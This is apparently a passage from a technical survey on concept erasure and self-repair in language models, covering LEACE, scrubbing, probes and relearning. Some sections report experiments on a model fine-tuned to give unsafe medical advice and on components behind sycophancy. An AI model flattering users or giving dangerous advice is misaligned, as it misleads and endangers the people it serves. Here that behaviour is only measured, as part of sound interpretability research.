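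In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. Erasure had only a mild effect on the model's predictions up to layer 8, and the largest effect at layer 11. This is consistent with later layers rebuilding the erased information, since more layers remain after an early edit. The same pattern would also appear if BERT used parts of speech only in its last few layers. Training new probes at every layer after the edit would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports no such test.

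### Scrubbing every layer

Concept scrubbing addresses recomputation by applying LEACE at each layer in turn:

1. Fit LEACE on the activations that enter the first layer, and edit them.
2. Run the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the result, and continue to the last layer.

The order of computing directions and editing layers matters because each edit changes the activations in later layers. Suppose the group averages at layer 2 differ by (3, 4) in the unedited model, but by (1, 0) after layer 1 is edited. Projecting out the direction computed from the unedited model, (0.6, 0.8), leaves a difference of (0.64, −0.48), so the concept is still linearly readable.

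Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from seven language models. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions at each layer. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | Concept scrubbing | Frequency baseline |
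|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did almost no harm, so the models evidently depend on the information that scrubbing removed. But after scrubbing, three of the Pythia models performed worse than the frequency baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that baseline, so scrubbing probably disrupted other computations too.

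Belrose and colleagues suggested testing scrubbing on much narrower concepts and measuring whether behaviour changes as expected. They also suggested scrubbing a model while it trains, but did not know whether the model would still learn the concept by encoding it nonlinearly.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used scrubbing to remove syntax from translation models. The models became only slightly less accurate at translating single words, which doesn't require syntax, so the damage was fairly selective. The paper used linear probes to check that the syntax was gone and concluded that nonlinear traces should be negligible, but linear probes cannot establish this after LEACE.

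### One direction may be only part of the concept

A concept can seem to occupy many directions because a researcher removed the wrong one. In an informal 2022 analysis, a researcher trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from the middle of a 48-layer GPT-2 model. Projecting out the classifier's direction lowered a new classifier's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and barely affected the model's output. The researcher had to remove more than five such directions before the output changed noticeably.

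RLACE, which trains a projection against a classifier, found a single direction whose removal lowered accuracy to about 50% and had a much larger effect on the output, with the model now sometimes writing "she" where "he" was appropriate. RLACE's direction and the classifier's direction had a cosine of 0.6. If the average difference between the two kinds of sentence lay entirely along RLACE's direction, projecting out the classifier's direction would leave √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of its length. Most of the linearly readable gender information at that layer therefore lay along one direction, which training the classifier had not found.

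Even removing the better direction did not reliably change behaviour. In one example, the unedited model called a person named Ezra "he" in all three continuations, and the edited model did so in two. When the researcher moved the activation to the opposite side of the direction, none of the continuations used "he". Three continuations are too few to estimate a rate. The edit affected only one layer, so the model could have obtained Ezra's gender from elsewhere in the network.

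An informal 2026 experiment gives better evidence that a behaviour can be spread over many components. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter searched through 1,008 components and selected 17 attention heads. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and copied the outputs of these heads from the original into the fine-tuned model. Another model rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had produced them.

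| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned to give bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The direction was the average difference between the two models' activations, so it should have captured much of what the fine-tuning changed. But the comparison favours the heads, because copying their outputs adds what a healthy model computed for the same question, while removing a direction only deletes part of the activations. The experimenter also ran the search only once. The method did work on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where restoring 14 components raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

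The same experimenter looked for components responsible for sycophancy. Disabling 12 of them lowered the share of sycophantic choices from 97% to 78%. No single component tested in the two most sensitive layers changed that share by more than three percentage points. Similarly, in the circuit study of Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the sycophancy coordinate removed less than a third of the effect of a sycophantic instruction.

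Removing the overlap between the directions for two behaviours may not separate the behaviours. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied pairs of behaviours that had become linked in a model. It took the steering vector for one behaviour and projected out the direction for the second, but steering with the resulting vector could still induce the second behaviour.

### Other components can compensate

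When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt. They measured how this changed the score of the model's preferred answer.

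When one component of a model is disabled, other components can compensate. If a component directly adds 0.5 to an answer's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

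Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

They attributed possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the final activation to a standard size. Suppose the final activation is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the answer's score is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. If we remove one head's contribution of (3, 4), the activation becomes (3, 4). Dividing by the old length would give a score of 0.3, but the new length is 5, so the score is still 0.6, even though no other component has changed its output. Projection also shortens activations, so normalisation could amplify any trace of a concept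 that an edit leaves behind.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of what looks like repair after a component is disabled is the loss of an opposing effect that was always there. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts 70% of that signal. Disabling the first component removes both the 10 and the subtraction of 7, so the score falls by only 3. It looks as if the model repaired 70% of the damage, but nothing replaced the missing signal.

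To test this, they used pairs of true and false statements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal that determined whether it answered "true" or "false". The researchers changed these neurons gradually from their normal value towards their value for the opposite statement. If λ is the remaining strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (fully reversed), the contribution of a later component should be

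own contribution + γλ,

where γ is fixed and is negative for a component that opposes the signal. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost would produce a bend instead of a straight line.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. The researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ among other components.

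Other experiments suggest that true backups also exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten attention heads in Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that suppress the leading answer gradually stopped doing so, while backup heads contributed more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether such growth has a real effect. It disabled a set of heads, then also held another head at its original output. If performance fell further, that head had been compensating. In 11 of 12 tests, heads whose contribution grew more also tended to compensate more.

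Only a true backup would restore the information lost when a concept is erased. It could do so along a different direction, so projecting out the original direction at every layer might not prevent it. But these experiments all disabled components rather than concepts, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also compensate for missing features, which is what matters for erasure.

### Further training can rebuild the concept

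Further training can undo an edit to a model's weights. The clearest evidence concerns factual knowledge. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two models and tested the models with four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. RMU, an earlier method, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 22.8%, which looks like complete erasure. The researchers then trained the edited models on a few paragraphs about each subject. With the earlier methods, Llama's accuracy rose to between 70% and 76%.

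Suslik and colleagues suspected that the earlier methods failed partly because they edited only feed-forward blocks, leaving the token embeddings unchanged. They therefore projected the directions for a subject out of the feed-forward weights and also subtracted related features from the embeddings of a few tokens. After retraining, accuracy was only 35%.

An erased concept can return even if later training is unrelated to it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased a logical rule from a network and then trained it on unrelated rules. The weights associated with the erased rule moved almost exactly back along the path they had taken during erasure, so the recovery was not random drift. The network computed logical formulas, so it is uncertain how often language models recover erased concepts this way.

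A concept may return more easily if the training that suppressed it was short. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained networks on an artificial grammar and then on a version without some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but at most levels of the grammar they retained enough to relearn them much faster than an untrained network could learn them. This advantage disappeared after much longer training without the rules.

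The evidence on behaviour is more encouraging. *Behavioral Couplings* linked pairs of behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B, trained the model not to show the second behaviour of each pair, then trained it to show the first. The first appeared in 98% to 100% of responses, and the second appeared in none of 100 responses for each of three pairs. However, this was an easier test than that of Suslik and colleagues, who retrained their models on the erased subjects, because the later training did not target the suppressed behaviour. The study also suppressed the behaviour through training rather than by removing a direction. These results therefore do not show whether a model would become sycophantic again if fine-tuned after a sycophancy edit.

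### Erasing a concept the model did not use

Conversely, a probe can detect a concept accurately even when erasing that concept hardly changes the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed a way to check for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a grammatical property from BERT with INLP, measured how much worse the model became at predicting words, and compared this effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean BERT used the property.

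In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with more precise erasers. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94.1%.

| | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before erasure | 74.7% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
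| Word prediction after LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| After as many random projections | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Word prediction after INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| After as many random projections | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much an edit will change a model's behaviour. A probe identified broad parts of speech most accurately, yet erasing them with LEACE lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.9 points. Erasing detailed parts of speech, which the probe identified slightly less accurately, lowered it by 23.2 points.

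The INLP results show why the random control is necessary. For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random projections, so its effect cannot be attributed to grammar. It used 779 and 765 projections in a 768-dimensional space, which leaves little of the representation intact. In the original study, INLP needed fewer projections, and detailed parts of speech clearly passed the test, with 12.3% accuracy after INLP compared with 56.5% for the random control.

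A second control adds the correct labels back after erasure. If the missing property caused the loss, this should restore performance. Accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties after LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations after INLP. The 97% is higher than BERT's original accuracy, so adding the labels did more than repair the damage.

Some readable concepts do affect behaviour. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that models represent whether a text contains the answer to a question, even when they invent one. Using LEACE to erase this information from the last layer of Flan-UL2 as it produced the first token of its answer lowered the model's score for recognising unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 31.2 out of 100. Its score on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8.

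### Removing a correlated feature instead

Erasure guided by a probe can also target the wrong feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a trained probe gives some weight to other features, even under conditions that favour learning only the intended concept.

Suppose activations have one number for gender (1 for women, −1 for men) and another for profession (1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons), and every woman in the training data is a nurse and every man a surgeon. Both the difference of means and the widest gap between the groups point along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves female nurses and male surgeons to (0, 0), which deletes their profession along with their gender. But it leaves a female surgeon, at (1, −1), and a male nurse, at (−1, 1), unchanged, so their activations still encode their gender.

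Even erasing the correct direction would not stop every probe from recovering the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language with two verbs, "go", which is always singular and accounts for 70% of uses, and "walk", which is always plural and accounts for the other 30%. A model stores the choice of verb along one axis and its number, singular or plural, along another. Erasing the number axis is the correct edit, but the activations still contain all 0.88 bits of information about number because the verb reveals it. Removing that information would require erasing the verb as well. A probe that succeeds after an edit may therefore be using a correlated feature that the edit was right to preserve.

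Guerner and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem. To break the correlation, they combine the part of an activation along the concept's direction with the remaining part of activations from other texts. They then look at the words the model itself would produce. By this measure, a single direction found with LEACE contained much of the information about whether an English verb was singular or plural. Changing the component along that direction also controlled whether two models wrote the singular or plural form. The same approach did not control grammatical gender in French.
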